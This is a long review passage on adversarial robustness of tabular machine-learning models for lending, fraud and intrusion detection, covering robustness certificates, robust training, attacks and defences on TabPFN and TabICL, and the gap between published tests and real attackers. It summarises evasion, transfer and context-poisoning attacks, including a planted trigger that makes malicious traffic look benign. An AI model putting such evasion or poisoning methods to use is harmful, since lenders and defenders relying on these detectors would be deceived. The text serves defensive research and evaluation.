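Suppose the score for the wrong class starts at 0.10, the model misclassifies the input if that score exceeds 0.50, and greedy search raises it to 0.30 with five changes. If γ is 1, no set of five changes can raise the score by more than 0.20 / 0.632 = 0.32. The score therefore cannot exceed 0.42, and the prediction is certified. If γ is 0.1, the limit on the increase is 2.1, which is too loose to certify the prediction because scores cannot exceed 1 anyway.

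This argument requires a value of γ that provably holds for the model. A guessed value gives only an estimate.

*Attack-free Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Robustness on Categorical Data* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes a score based on how sensitive a model is to each feature. The score needs no attack and can help to compare or train models, but it does not prove that a particular prediction is safe.

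### Guarantees for the average loss

Distributionally robust training protects a model's average performance instead of individual predictions. Selvi, Belbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Wasserstein Logistic Regression with Mixed Features*, choose the weights β that

minimise the [ maximum over distributions Q with W(Q, data) ≤ ε of the average loss under Q ].

W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that rows have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The calculation therefore needs a distance between individual rows that covers both kinds of feature. Selvi and colleagues use

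‖x − x′‖ + (number of changed categories)^(1/q) + κ · 1[y ≠ y′],

where x here stands for the numeric features only, q sets how quickly the distance grows with the number of changed categories, and κ is the cost of changing a label. An infinite κ keeps the labels fixed, as in an evasion attack.

The whole dataset shares the budget ε. With 1,000 loan applications, q = 1 and ε = 0.01, the applications can move by a total distance of 10. An adversary could change one category in each of ten applications, or ten categories in a single application. The training objective limits the average loss in both cases, but the prediction for any one applicant may change.

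A limit on the average loss also limits the error rate. Logistic regression has a loss of at least log 2, or 0.693, on every row it misclassifies. If the worst-case average loss is 0.2, the model misclassifies at most 0.2 / 0.693 = 29% of rows under any distribution within the budget.

Treating categories as continuous numbers undermines this method. In a simulation, Selvi and colleagues used one feature with the possible values −1 and 1. When they treated it as continuous, the worst-case distribution gave some probability to a value of 15,312. Training against this impossible value shrank the feature's weight too far towards zero. Restricting the adversary to real categories removed the problem.

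The restriction makes training harder, because the optimisation has a constraint for every row and every combination of categories. Eight features with ten values each give 100 million combinations per row. Selvi and colleagues start with few constraints, solve the problem, find the combination whose constraint the solution violates most, add that constraint and repeat. Finding that combination is fast in logistic regression, since each feature contributes separately. The method picks the most harmful value for each feature, ranks the features by harm, and checks how many to change.

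One version of the method had the lowest error, or tied for it, on 12 of 14 categorical datasets. On a medical dataset of 148 patients, the error fell from 21.2% with ordinary logistic regression to 16.7%, while on a dataset of car ratings it stayed at 4.7%. These results show that the method can reduce overfitting, but they do not measure resistance to attacks, because the tests included no attacker.

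Belbasi, Selvi and Wiesemann (2023), in *It's All in the Mix*, extend the approach to other linear classifiers and to regression. They also add a weight that sets how much a change of category counts relative to a numeric change. The weight is the same for every category, so it cannot reflect that a hotmail.com address is cheaper than an earthlink.net one.

### Costs, relations and small radii

Most of these certificates limit the number or size of changes, and neither limit matches what an attacker can afford. At the prices Kireev and colleagues estimated, a fraudster can report another device and use a hotmail.com address for a total of $0.22. A certificate for one changed category does not cover these two changes, but it does cover a switch to an rr.com address, which nobody can obtain. A proof is still valid if its region includes impossible rows, but the model may fail to get a certificate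 because of a row that no attacker could submit.

A certificate can also cover less than it seems to when features are related. For example, a certificate that the prediction stays the same when any one feature changes does not cover a false income, because the loan-to-income ratio changes too. The certificate must also hold for rows in which only the ratio changes, even though such rows cannot occur.

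Exhaustive search avoids both problems and suits forms with few changeable categories. With a tree ensemble, it can cover numeric features too. Suppose an applicant can falsify only income and housing status, which has three possible values. If the trees split on income at 50 values and on the ratio at 30, then for a fixed loan amount the output can change at no more than 80 incomes, which divide the possible incomes into at most 81 intervals. Testing one income from each interval with each housing status, and recalculating the ratio each time, takes at most 243 predictions. If the ensemble rejects all of these applications, no false income or housing status can get this loan approved. The evaluator can also skip any combination that costs more than the applicant would pay. The number of predictions multiplies with each additional feature, so this approach works only when the attacker can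 change a few of them.

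## Are tabular foundation models easier or harder to fool?

A lender has to train the models discussed so far on its own loans. With a tabular foundation model, the lender can skip this step. The model's developers train it once, mostly on artificial tables. The lender then supplies labelled past loans, called the context, together with each new application, and the model predicts the application's label in one pass without changing its weights.

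Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *TabICLv2*, describe the training behind this. The developers draw an artificial table, hide some of its labels, and adjust the weights θ to

minimise the average of −log q(y | x, C, θ),

where C is the set of labelled context rows, x is a row with a hidden label y, and q is the probability that the model gives to y. Qu and colleagues used about 35 million artificial tables. An evasion attack on the finished model changes x and leaves both θ and C alone.

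### From context rows to a prediction

Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* that TabPFNv2 behaves much like a weighted vote among the labels of the context rows. In the tenth of its twelve layers, each new row puts most of its attention on a few context rows, and the labels of those rows closely match the final prediction. Forcing this layer to weight all context rows equally reduced average accuracy from 87% to 49%, no better than always choosing the most common class.

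TabICLv2 instead behaves as if it averages its internal representations of the context rows in each class, then picks the class whose average is nearest to the new row. On 49 datasets, this rule reaches 85.4% accuracy, compared with 86.4% for the full model.

The first TabPFN took only clean numeric data, and later versions added support for categorical columns. Users can now pass in categories as text, according to the *Changelog* (2026) of Prior Labs, the company behind TabPFN. Categories still become numbers inside the network. The *TabPFN-3.5* report (Prior Labs, 2026) explains that the model multiplies each standardised value by a set of learned frequencies and takes the sine and cosine of the results. This helps with integer-coded categorical columns that have many values. If gmail.com has the code 2,310 and gmx.com has 2,311, their standardised codes are almost identical, but a high-frequency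 sine can still separate them.

The attacks below were run on TabPFNv2, its successor TabPFN-2.5, and versions of TabICL. None was run on TabPFN-3.5, the current version, which was released in September 2026 and is the default in Prior Labs' software. TabPFN-3.5 accepts up to a million context rows and 6,000 features, compared with 10,000 rows and 500 features for TabPFNv2. The newest version of TabICL is TabICLv2, from February 2026.

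### Constrained attacks on the new row

Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, attacked TabPFNv2 and the first TabICL on three TabularBench datasets. Their attacker knows the weights and the context. They used CAPGD and CAA, the constraint-aware attacks described earlier, with a budget of 0.5. As in TabularBench, accuracy here means the share of defaults, phishing addresses or dying patients that the model detects. The table shows it before and after CAA:

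| Model | Loans | Phishing | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7% → 9.0% | 97.1% → 25.2% | 70.7% → 30.8% |
| TabICL | 59.6% → 10.2% | 96.7% → 20.2% | 75.5% → 30.5% |
| XGBoost | 67.9% → 10.3% | 97.4% → 16.3% | 80.4% → 35.7% |
| Random forest | 64.6% → 27.5% | 95.9% → 48.3% | 49.3% → 11.0% |
| TabTransformer | 70.2% → 5.6% | 93.6% → 8.3% | 75.5% → 46.0% |
| STG | 66.0% → 52.6% | 93.3% → 56.9% | 77.6% → 63.6% |

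Foundation models are more vulnerable than STG but about as vulnerable as XGBoost. Djilani and colleagues conclude that they are generally more vulnerable than the best conventional models, which is true only of the comparison with STG. On loans, the attack disguises 85% of the defaults that TabPFNv2 catches, compared with 83% for TabICL and 85% for XGBoost. The foundation models do slightly better than XGBoost on phishing, and about the same or slightly worse on patients.

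The comparison overstates how robust the tree ensembles are. CAPGD needs a gradient, so they were tested only against the genetic search in the second half of CAA, which missed many adversarial examples. Rows altered to fool VIME, a conventional network, cut the random forest's accuracy on loans to 6.5%, compared with 27.5% in the table.

The foundation models' robust accuracy figures are also too high. When Djilani and colleagues lengthened the genetic search from 50 to 200 generations, both models' robust accuracy on phishing fell by more than half. They also ran each model once per prediction, although these models normally average several runs on differently prepared copies of the table. Using a single run made little difference to clean accuracy, but they did not report whether averaging makes the models harder to attack.

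### Using a foundation model to attack other models

An attacker can download a foundation model, give it some labelled loans as context, and use it as a substitute for a lender's real model without training anything. Djilani and colleagues tested how well the resulting adversarial examples transfer to tree ensembles. Lower accuracy means a more successful attack:

| Examples made for | Loans: forest, XGBoost | Phishing: forest, XGBoost | Patients: forest, XGBoost |
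|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 64.6%, 67.9% | 95.9%, 97.4% | 49.3%, 80.4% |
| TabPFNv2 | 30.8%, 32.7% | 82.2%, 53.1% | 29.0%, 57.3% |
| TabICL | 34.8%, 36.8% | 86.5%, 61.3% | 27.7%, 56.7% |
| The other tree ensemble | 39.2%, 42.1% | 78.8%, 63.0% | 33.6%, 72.3% |
| Most effective conventional network | 6.5%, 10.2% | 76.3%, 46.6% | 11.9%, 60.8% |

Both foundation models are better substitutes than the other tree ensemble in every case except against the forest trained on the phishing data. In most cases at least one conventional network works even better, but an attacker would not know in advance which one to train because the best choice depends on the dataset. VIME is the most effective against both tree ensembles on the loan data, while the most effective network on the other datasets is RLN, TabTransformer or TabNet.

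Because the weights are public, the context is the main thing a defender can keep secret. On the loan data, an attacker with TabPFNv2's exact context reduced the model's accuracy to 9.2%. With a different sample of 10,000 loans from the same source, the attacker reduced it only to 32.6%, and with a tenth of the real context, to 46.0%. On the patient data, having the exact context hardly helped the attacker.

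Keeping the context secret gives limited protection, though. Adversarial examples made for VIME reduced accuracy on loans to 9.9% for TabPFNv2 and 8.8% for TabICL, about as low as the direct attacks did. An attacker with plenty of similar loan data can therefore succeed without seeing the context.

### Hardening the weights or the context

Djilani and colleagues tested two defences. The first, adversarial fine-tuning, applies ordinary adversarial training to a model that needs a context:

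1. Divide the labelled rows into several parts.
2. Treat one part as new rows and the others as context.
3. Attack the new rows with a budget of 0.3.
4. Update the weights so that the model classifies the altered rows correctly.
5. Repeat with each part in turn, then divide the rows again, for up to 20 rounds.

The second defence, which they call adversarial in-context learning, leaves the weights alone. It follows the same steps, but step 4 puts the altered rows into the context in place of the originals, with their correct labels. When the next part comes under attack, the context already contains altered rows. Each attack starts from the original version of a row, so the changes never build up beyond the budget. The goal is to

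minimise over context changes δ* the average of [ maximum over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y, given C + δ*) ].

The procedure picks context changes that fool the model rather than changes that lower the loss, so it does not solve this problem directly. It may still help because of how the models use their context. If the context contains a default disguised as a safe loan and labelled "default", a new applicant with a similar disguise will resemble it.

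The table shows robust accuracy under CAA. The column headings give what each defence changed and which attack supplied the altered rows:

| Data and model | No defence | Weights, CAPGD | Weights, CAA | Context, CAPGD | Context, CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, TabPFNv2 | 9.0% | 12.8% | 12.0% | 14.7% | 41.2% |
| Loans, TabICL | 10.2% | 4.3% | 20.4% | 20.8% | 39.6% |
| Phishing, TabPFNv2 | 25.2% | 31.8% | 31.2% | 25.9% | 69.4% |
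| Phishing, TabICL | 20.2% | 16.8% | 22.6% | 31.0% | 75.6% |
| Patients, TabPFNv2 | 30.8% | 25.7% | 31.1% | 42.5% | 51.5% |
| Patients, TabICL | 30.5% | 14.8% | 32.2% | 50.3% | 54.7% |

Replacing context rows with CAA's examples gives the best result in every row of the results table. Fine-tuning helps little, and with CAPGD it makes four of the six models less robust. On the phishing dataset, TabPFNv2 does better with either kind of fine-tuning than with a context altered by CAPGD, although the paper states that changing the context beats fine-tuning in all cases.

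That same phishing model, TabPFNv2 with CAPGD's examples in its context, has 94.7% accuracy under CAPGD but 25.9% under CAA, so the choice of test matters. The best defence might have a similar gap between attacks, since Djilani and colleagues used CAA both to build its context and to test it. The examples made for VIME, which worked so well on the undefended models, would be a useful second test.

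Replacing the context with CAA's examples slightly raises the false positive rate on unaltered data. Based on the reported accuracy and recall, the share of good borrowers that TabPFNv2 rejects rises from 30% to 31%. For TabICL, the share of legitimate addresses flagged rises from 4% to 6%, and the share of surviving patients flagged rises from 16% to 18%.

Conventional networks with adversarial training still do better on loans. Under attack, RLN catches 90% of the defaults that it catches without an attack, while for TabPFNv2 the figure is 68%. On phishing, however, the hardened TabICL balances robustness and false alarms well. Its robust accuracy is between those of the adversarially trained TabTransformer and STG in TabularBench, and it flags fewer legitimate addresses than either.

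### Perturbations aimed at the voting mechanism

Biloš and colleagues used their account of how the models predict to design perturbations that should hurt them. These alter the context or the whole table, so they do not represent an applicant who edits one row. For example:

- **Hub poisoning** flips the labels of the context rows that are closest on average to all the others, because such rows can influence many votes.
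- **Rank warping** replaces values with their ranks within a column, which keeps their order but removes the distances between them.
- **Signal burial** shrinks the directions in which the data vary most and stretches the rest.

Biloš and colleagues also trained XGBoost and a plain neural network from scratch on the same altered data. The table gives the average change in accuracy over 24 datasets, in percentage points:

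| Perturbation | TabPFNv2 | TabICLv2 | XGBoost | Plain network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub poisoning | −3.9 | −3.3 | −4.8 | −2.8 |
| Rank warping | −8.0 | −10.1 | −7.6 | −4.3 |
| Signal burial | −8.3 | −5.0 | −11.1 | −10.2 |
| Extra noisy context rows | −1.5 | −0.6 | −1.6 | −2.7 |

They compare the foundation models with the plain network and conclude that hub poisoning and rank warping exploit the way foundation models read their context. But XGBoost, an ordinary tree ensemble that doesn't read context this way, shares much of the weakness. It lost more accuracy than either foundation model under hub poisoning and almost as much as TabPFNv2 under rank warping. The foundation models also started with higher accuracy and, on average, remained at least as accurate as XGBoost after every perturbation.

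XGBoost's drop in performance under rank warping is odd, because a tree's splits depend only on the order of values. A cube-root transform, which also preserves order, did not hurt its performance. Ranking may have put the context and test rows on different scales. If the two sets were ranked separately, a median income would rank 400th among 800 context rows but 100th among 200 test rows. Part of the drop would then come from this mismatch rather than from losing the distances between values.

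On 16 datasets with at least one categorical column, rank warping lowered TabPFNv2's score by 17.2 points and TabICLv2's by 21.0 points. Biloš and colleagues had coded the categories as integers, so the warp also replaced these codes with ranks. If the same category received different numbers in the context and test rows, a large drop is unsurprising and is little evidence of how the models would respond to an applicant who switches from renting to owning.

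They also trained tree ensembles that handle categories natively, but tested them only on unaltered data, because several of the perturbations work only on numeric codes. On the 16 datasets, TabICLv2 had 78.9% accuracy, TabPFNv2 77.4%, XGBoost 77.3% and CatBoost 76.7%. It remains unknown whether native handling makes trees more robust than foundation models.

### Comparing an attack with random noise

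Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (November 2026) compared TabPFN-2.5, TabICL and XGBoost on two network intrusion datasets, CIC-IDS2017 and N-BaIoT, in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*. Each model had 2,000 labelled rows, used as context by the foundation models and as training data by XGBoost. For each model, they trained a small neural network to imitate its predicted probabilities, ran a version of PGD on the imitation, and submitted the altered rows to the real model. Because all three models faced the same kind of attack, this comparison is fairer to the foundation models than the one by Djilani and colleagues.

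They also added random noise to the same rows. The noise changed each feature by a random amount within the attack's l-infinity budget, measured in standard deviations. The table shows by how many percentage points the attack's success rate exceeded that of the noise:

| Model | CIC-IDS2017 | N-BaIoT |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.5 | 38.0 at a budget of 0.2 | 54.3 at 0.3 |
| XGBoost | 38.5 at 0.3 | 52.0 at 0.1, 38.6 at 0.5 |
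| TabICL | 35.1 at 0.05, 0.6 at 0.5 | 0.1 at 0.05, 51.4 at 0.5 |

Optimised changes fool all three models. At the largest budget on CIC-IDS2017, however, random noise fools TabICL almost as often as the attack does, so the high success rate there is not evidence of a powerful attack. The model fails on almost any change of that size. An attacker therefore needs no knowledge of the model, and training it against carefully chosen changes may be the wrong remedy.

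The attack's advantage over the random-noise control may come partly from making larger changes. Noise drawn uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5 changes a feature by 0.25 on average, whereas PGD usually pushes many features to the limit of 0.5. Noise that moves every feature by exactly 0.5, up or down at random, would isolate the effect of choosing the direction.

The success rate also counts every changed prediction, including those where the model starts to flag harmless traffic. If noise makes TabICL flag nearly everything, the rate will be high even though no intruder benefits. All features were numeric. The attack could change any of them, and Nassiri and colleagues enforced no relations between them, so many of the altered rows may describe traffic that cannot exist.

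An attacker can also fool a tabular foundation model by altering its context. Nassiri and colleagues changed 10 of the 2,000 context rows by setting a few features to an extreme value, the trigger, and labelling the rows as benign. When they added the trigger to malicious traffic from CIC-IDS2017, TabPFN-2.5 classified 95.9% of it as benign and TabICL 99.7%. This attack requires access to both the context and the new row. XGBoost was unaffected, but it had trained on clean data, so this does not show that it would resist the same poisoned rows.

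### What about changes of category?

These studies suggest that TabPFN and TabICL are about as easy to fool as XGBoost on numeric features. They do not test whether this also holds when an attacker changes one named category to another. Nassiri and colleagues used no categorical features, and Biloš and colleagues did not let an attacker choose a new category. Djilani and colleagues used loan data that contain categories, but a budget of 0.5 is probably too small to change one, as in the earlier experiments with CAA. They also list 47 input columns for 28 loan features, which suggests one-hot encoding. If so, the experiment bypassed the models' own handling of categories.

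TabPFN-3.5's encoding uses sines and cosines, which help the model distinguish neighbouring category codes. Nobody has measured whether they also make it easier for an attacker to find a category that flips the prediction. A gradient attack would test this poorly because the order of the codes is arbitrary.

The cost-aware graph search by Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso would suit these models better, since it needs only their scores and can assign a separate cost to each change. Speed should not be a serious obstacle for small tests. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5 can process the context once, store the result, and then score new rows in well under a second.

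## How well do published tests reflect real attackers?

Few of the experiments described so far began with evidence about what attackers do. Dyrmishi and colleagues examined how common this is in 53 papers that introduce attacks on tabular models. The papers appeared from 2018 to 2024 and contain 61 attacks, 58 of them on classifiers. The table shows how many papers addressed each practical question:

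| Question | Papers, out of 53 |
|---|---|
| How often does the attack succeed? | 53 |
| Are the altered rows valid in any respect? | 44 |
| – Do values keep their types and ranges? | 38 |
| – Which features can change? | 33 |
| – Do relations between features still hold? | 28 |
| Does the attack work on defended models? | 19 |
| How much time or how many queries does it need? | 18 |
| Do the altered rows fool another model? | 15 |
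| Do the altered rows look plausible? | 11 |
| Does the true class stay the same? | 6 |

In 34 of the papers, the success rate therefore measures only how often attacks work against a defender who has taken no precautions. Some of the counts are also generous. Two of the 11 papers on plausibility did little more than round whole numbers and keep values within range. Several papers relied on a generative model that imitates real rows to preserve relations between features, although Dyrmishi and colleagues cite a study in which up to 99% of generated rows broke the rules.

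Dyrmishi and colleagues found only one paper, on credit scoring, that measured success by the money the bank lost. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso used a similar measure, calculating their attackers' profits.

### Datasets without an attacker

The 53 papers used 61 datasets, more than half of which appear in only one paper, so few results are comparable. The most popular dataset, NSL-KDD, appears in eight papers and is a revised version of intrusion data from a 1999 competition. Robustness on such old traffic may be weak evidence of how robust a current detector is.

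One paper tested its attack on data about spam, breast cancer, iris flowers, wine, telescope signals and robot movements. Of these, only spam has an obvious attacker. When nobody has a reason to cheat, researchers can't base the budget (the largest change allowed) on what a real attacker would do. Andriushchenko and Hein, for example, allowed changes six times as large on breast cancer data as on diabetes data, and other budgets would have given other robustness figures. Such data can still show which of two training methods better resists the same changes.

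Simonetto and colleagues were stricter when they chose datasets for TabularBench. Each dataset had to be public, come from a real application, support a meaningful two-class task and have known relations between features. They found only five. One of these, the intensive-care data, has no obvious attacker, since it is hard to see who would gain by making a dying patient look likely to survive.

If nobody has documented the relations between features, an attack can break them without anyone noticing, which makes a model look easier to fool than it is. Rules mined from the data can make it look too hard to fool by excluding rows that an attacker could submit.

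### What public fraud data leave out

Banks and payment firms must protect customers' privacy, so public fraud data differ from the data a working detector uses. Three of the 53 papers use a set of European card payments in which the publishers replaced every feature except time and amount with principal components, which are weighted sums of the original features. A fraudster can switch devices, but cannot raise one component by 0.1 without changing any of the other 27. An attack that does this makes the model look less robust than it is. A small perturbation budget may also exclude an easy change of device that shifts many components at once, which makes the model look more robust than it is. Researchers cannot tell which error is larger without the original features.

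Many columns in the IEEE-CIS dataset have undisclosed meanings. Researchers can estimate the price of a new email address, but they cannot tell which of these columns would change with it.

Two of the datasets that Kireev and colleagues used were synthetic. The bank account applications came from a generator trained on real applications, and the third dataset was a simulation. If a generator fails to reproduce a relationship between features that would expose a disguised application, a model trained on its output will look easier to fool than the bank's own model.

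Kireev and colleagues also balanced their data so that half the rows were fraudulent, whereas 1.2% of the payments Melo and colleagues studied were fraudulent. If a detector catches 80% of fraud and flags 10% of genuine payments, 89% of its alarms are correct on balanced data, but only 9% are correct when 1.2% of payments are fraudulent.

Balancing the test data can hide how many false alarms a defence adds. On balanced IEEE-CIS data, robust embeddings lowered LightGBM's clean accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. If the whole loss came from genuine payments, a firm with 1.2% fraud would get about 37,500 more false alarms per million payments, compared with 12,000 actual frauds. Overall accuracy on unbalanced data would be no better a measure, because it would hardly fall even if the classifier missed every fraudulent payment.

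Fraud labels are also incomplete. Fraudulent payments that nobody discovered are labelled as genuine, so tests may leave out the fraudsters who were best at evading detection.

### What is known about real attackers

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that real attackers use simple tactics, and that security teams have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial machine learning. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incidents caused by adversarial examples.

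Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a phishing detector in commercial use. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 phishing samples, which experts had to check by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found evasion techniques that are decades old. However, a gradient attack that made the detector confident in the wrong answer would not have appeared among the uncertain cases. The researchers conclude only that they cannot yet prove that real attackers compute gradients.

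A 2021 contest challenged teams to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners were the last to submit a solution and the third-placed team was the first, so using fewer queries did not mean a faster attack. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none measured human effort.

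Surveys of practitioners also found few cases. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 people, of whom 17% said they had seen someone or something circumvent an AI system. Only five described an attack on machine learning itself, and three of those were evasion. In one, job seekers gamed a recruitment system. The other two were image errors in autonomous vehicles, which the respondents doubted were intentional. None concerned fraud, credit or network intrusion, but only about seven participants worked in finance or insurance.

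*When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) combined earlier reports with new ones and found only 32 AI security incidents of all kinds. Many resulted from poor security or privacy practice. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (May 2026) repeated the earlier finding that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detector.

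Documented cases of optimised attacks on fraud, credit or intrusion models are therefore rare, and none of these studies identifies one. Their rarity is weak evidence that such attacks do not happen, because a successful false application looks like an ordinary default to a lender, and a bank that discovers an evasion has little reason to publicise it. Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024) noted in *Position* that nobody had even proposed a way to collect reports of AI security incidents.

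### Does deployment favour the defender?

Attackers usually have less access than researchers assume. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 practitioners. Only 4.1% said that outsiders could both submit inputs and access the model itself, as a white-box attack requires. Another question was how many queries outsiders could make:

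| Queries allowed | Share of practitioners |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | about 16% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | about 16% |
| No answer | 19.1% |

Query limits help against attacks that learn from the model's answers. A limit of 100 queries would have stopped the contest winners. It would also have stopped forward stepwise greedy search, which needed at least 24,000 queries per row. It would not stop a transfer attack, which can succeed with a single submission if the attacker has similar data for training a substitute model. A per-account limit is also weak if a fraudster can open many accounts.

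Features that the lender computes in secret help against white-box and transfer attacks, because the attacker's copy of the model lacks some of the inputs. They help less against an attacker who can query the whole system. An applicant who changes the claimed income and sees the new decision learns the combined effect of every feature derived from income, without knowing what those features are.

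Manual review helps most against attacks that make the smallest possible change, since these tend to leave a row just past the decision boundary, where the model is uncertain. An attacker can respond by making larger changes until the model is confident. A reviewer who asks for a payslip makes it harder to lie about income, but reviewers have limited time and may never see an application that the model confidently approves.

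Retraining can make an attacker's knowledge out of date. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that evasion is especially impractical against detectors that change over time. But adversarial examples often transfer between models, so some will also fool the new version. Retraining helps more if the defender has found and correctly labelled the disguised rows. This may take only days if a cardholder reports a stolen card, but it can take years for a loan to default. If undiscovered fraud enters the training data labelled as genuine, retraining can reinforce the mistake.

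These measures can also work together. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers that mix machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block large-scale attacks, such as those that rely on many queries, and the system does not respond instantly. A spammer has to get past every layer with little feedback, so a robustness figure for one model does not measure the security of the whole system.

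*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) concludes that many threats do not justify the drawbacks of a robust model, because an attack is unlikely or measures outside the model work better. It also identifies cases where a robust model is necessary. Whether a lender needs one probably depends on how much accuracy its model would lose without the features that applicants can change.

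### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist outsiders who try to alter their outputs by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, they must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that use "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

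The article requires security measures that suit the circumstances and the risks, which seems to allow query limits and manual review as well as robust training. It does not specify an attack, a perturbation budget or a minimum robust accuracy, so a lender could cite a weak test as evidence of compliance unless regulators or technical standards require a stronger one.

These duties do not cover fraud detection, because the Act's entry on creditworthiness exempts systems that detect financial fraud. They probably do not cover intrusion detectors either, since under the Act's recitals, components used solely for cybersecurity are not safety components of critical infrastructure.

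The duties for credit scoring were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026).

### What a credible test should report

- **The attacker:** who they are, what they gain, which features they can change and at what cost, and why the original label remains correct after the change.
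- **Errors in each class:** the share of fraud or defaults caught before and after the attack, and the share of honest cases flagged, with the number of false alarms expected at the real rate of fraud or default.
- **Validity:** which relations the attack enforces, where the rules come from, and how many altered rows satisfy all of them.
- **Categories:** whether the budget allows a change of category, and how many successful attacks include one.
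- **Strength of the attack:** results from several kinds of attack, including transfer from another model, and evidence that a longer search does not find many more adversarial examples.
- **Access:** how many queries the attacker makes, and what the system reveals after each one.
- **Baselines:** results for random changes of the same size, and for a model that ignores every feature the attacker can change.
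- **Code and altered rows:** enough for others to repeat the test. Only 21 of the 61 attacks that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed have public code.
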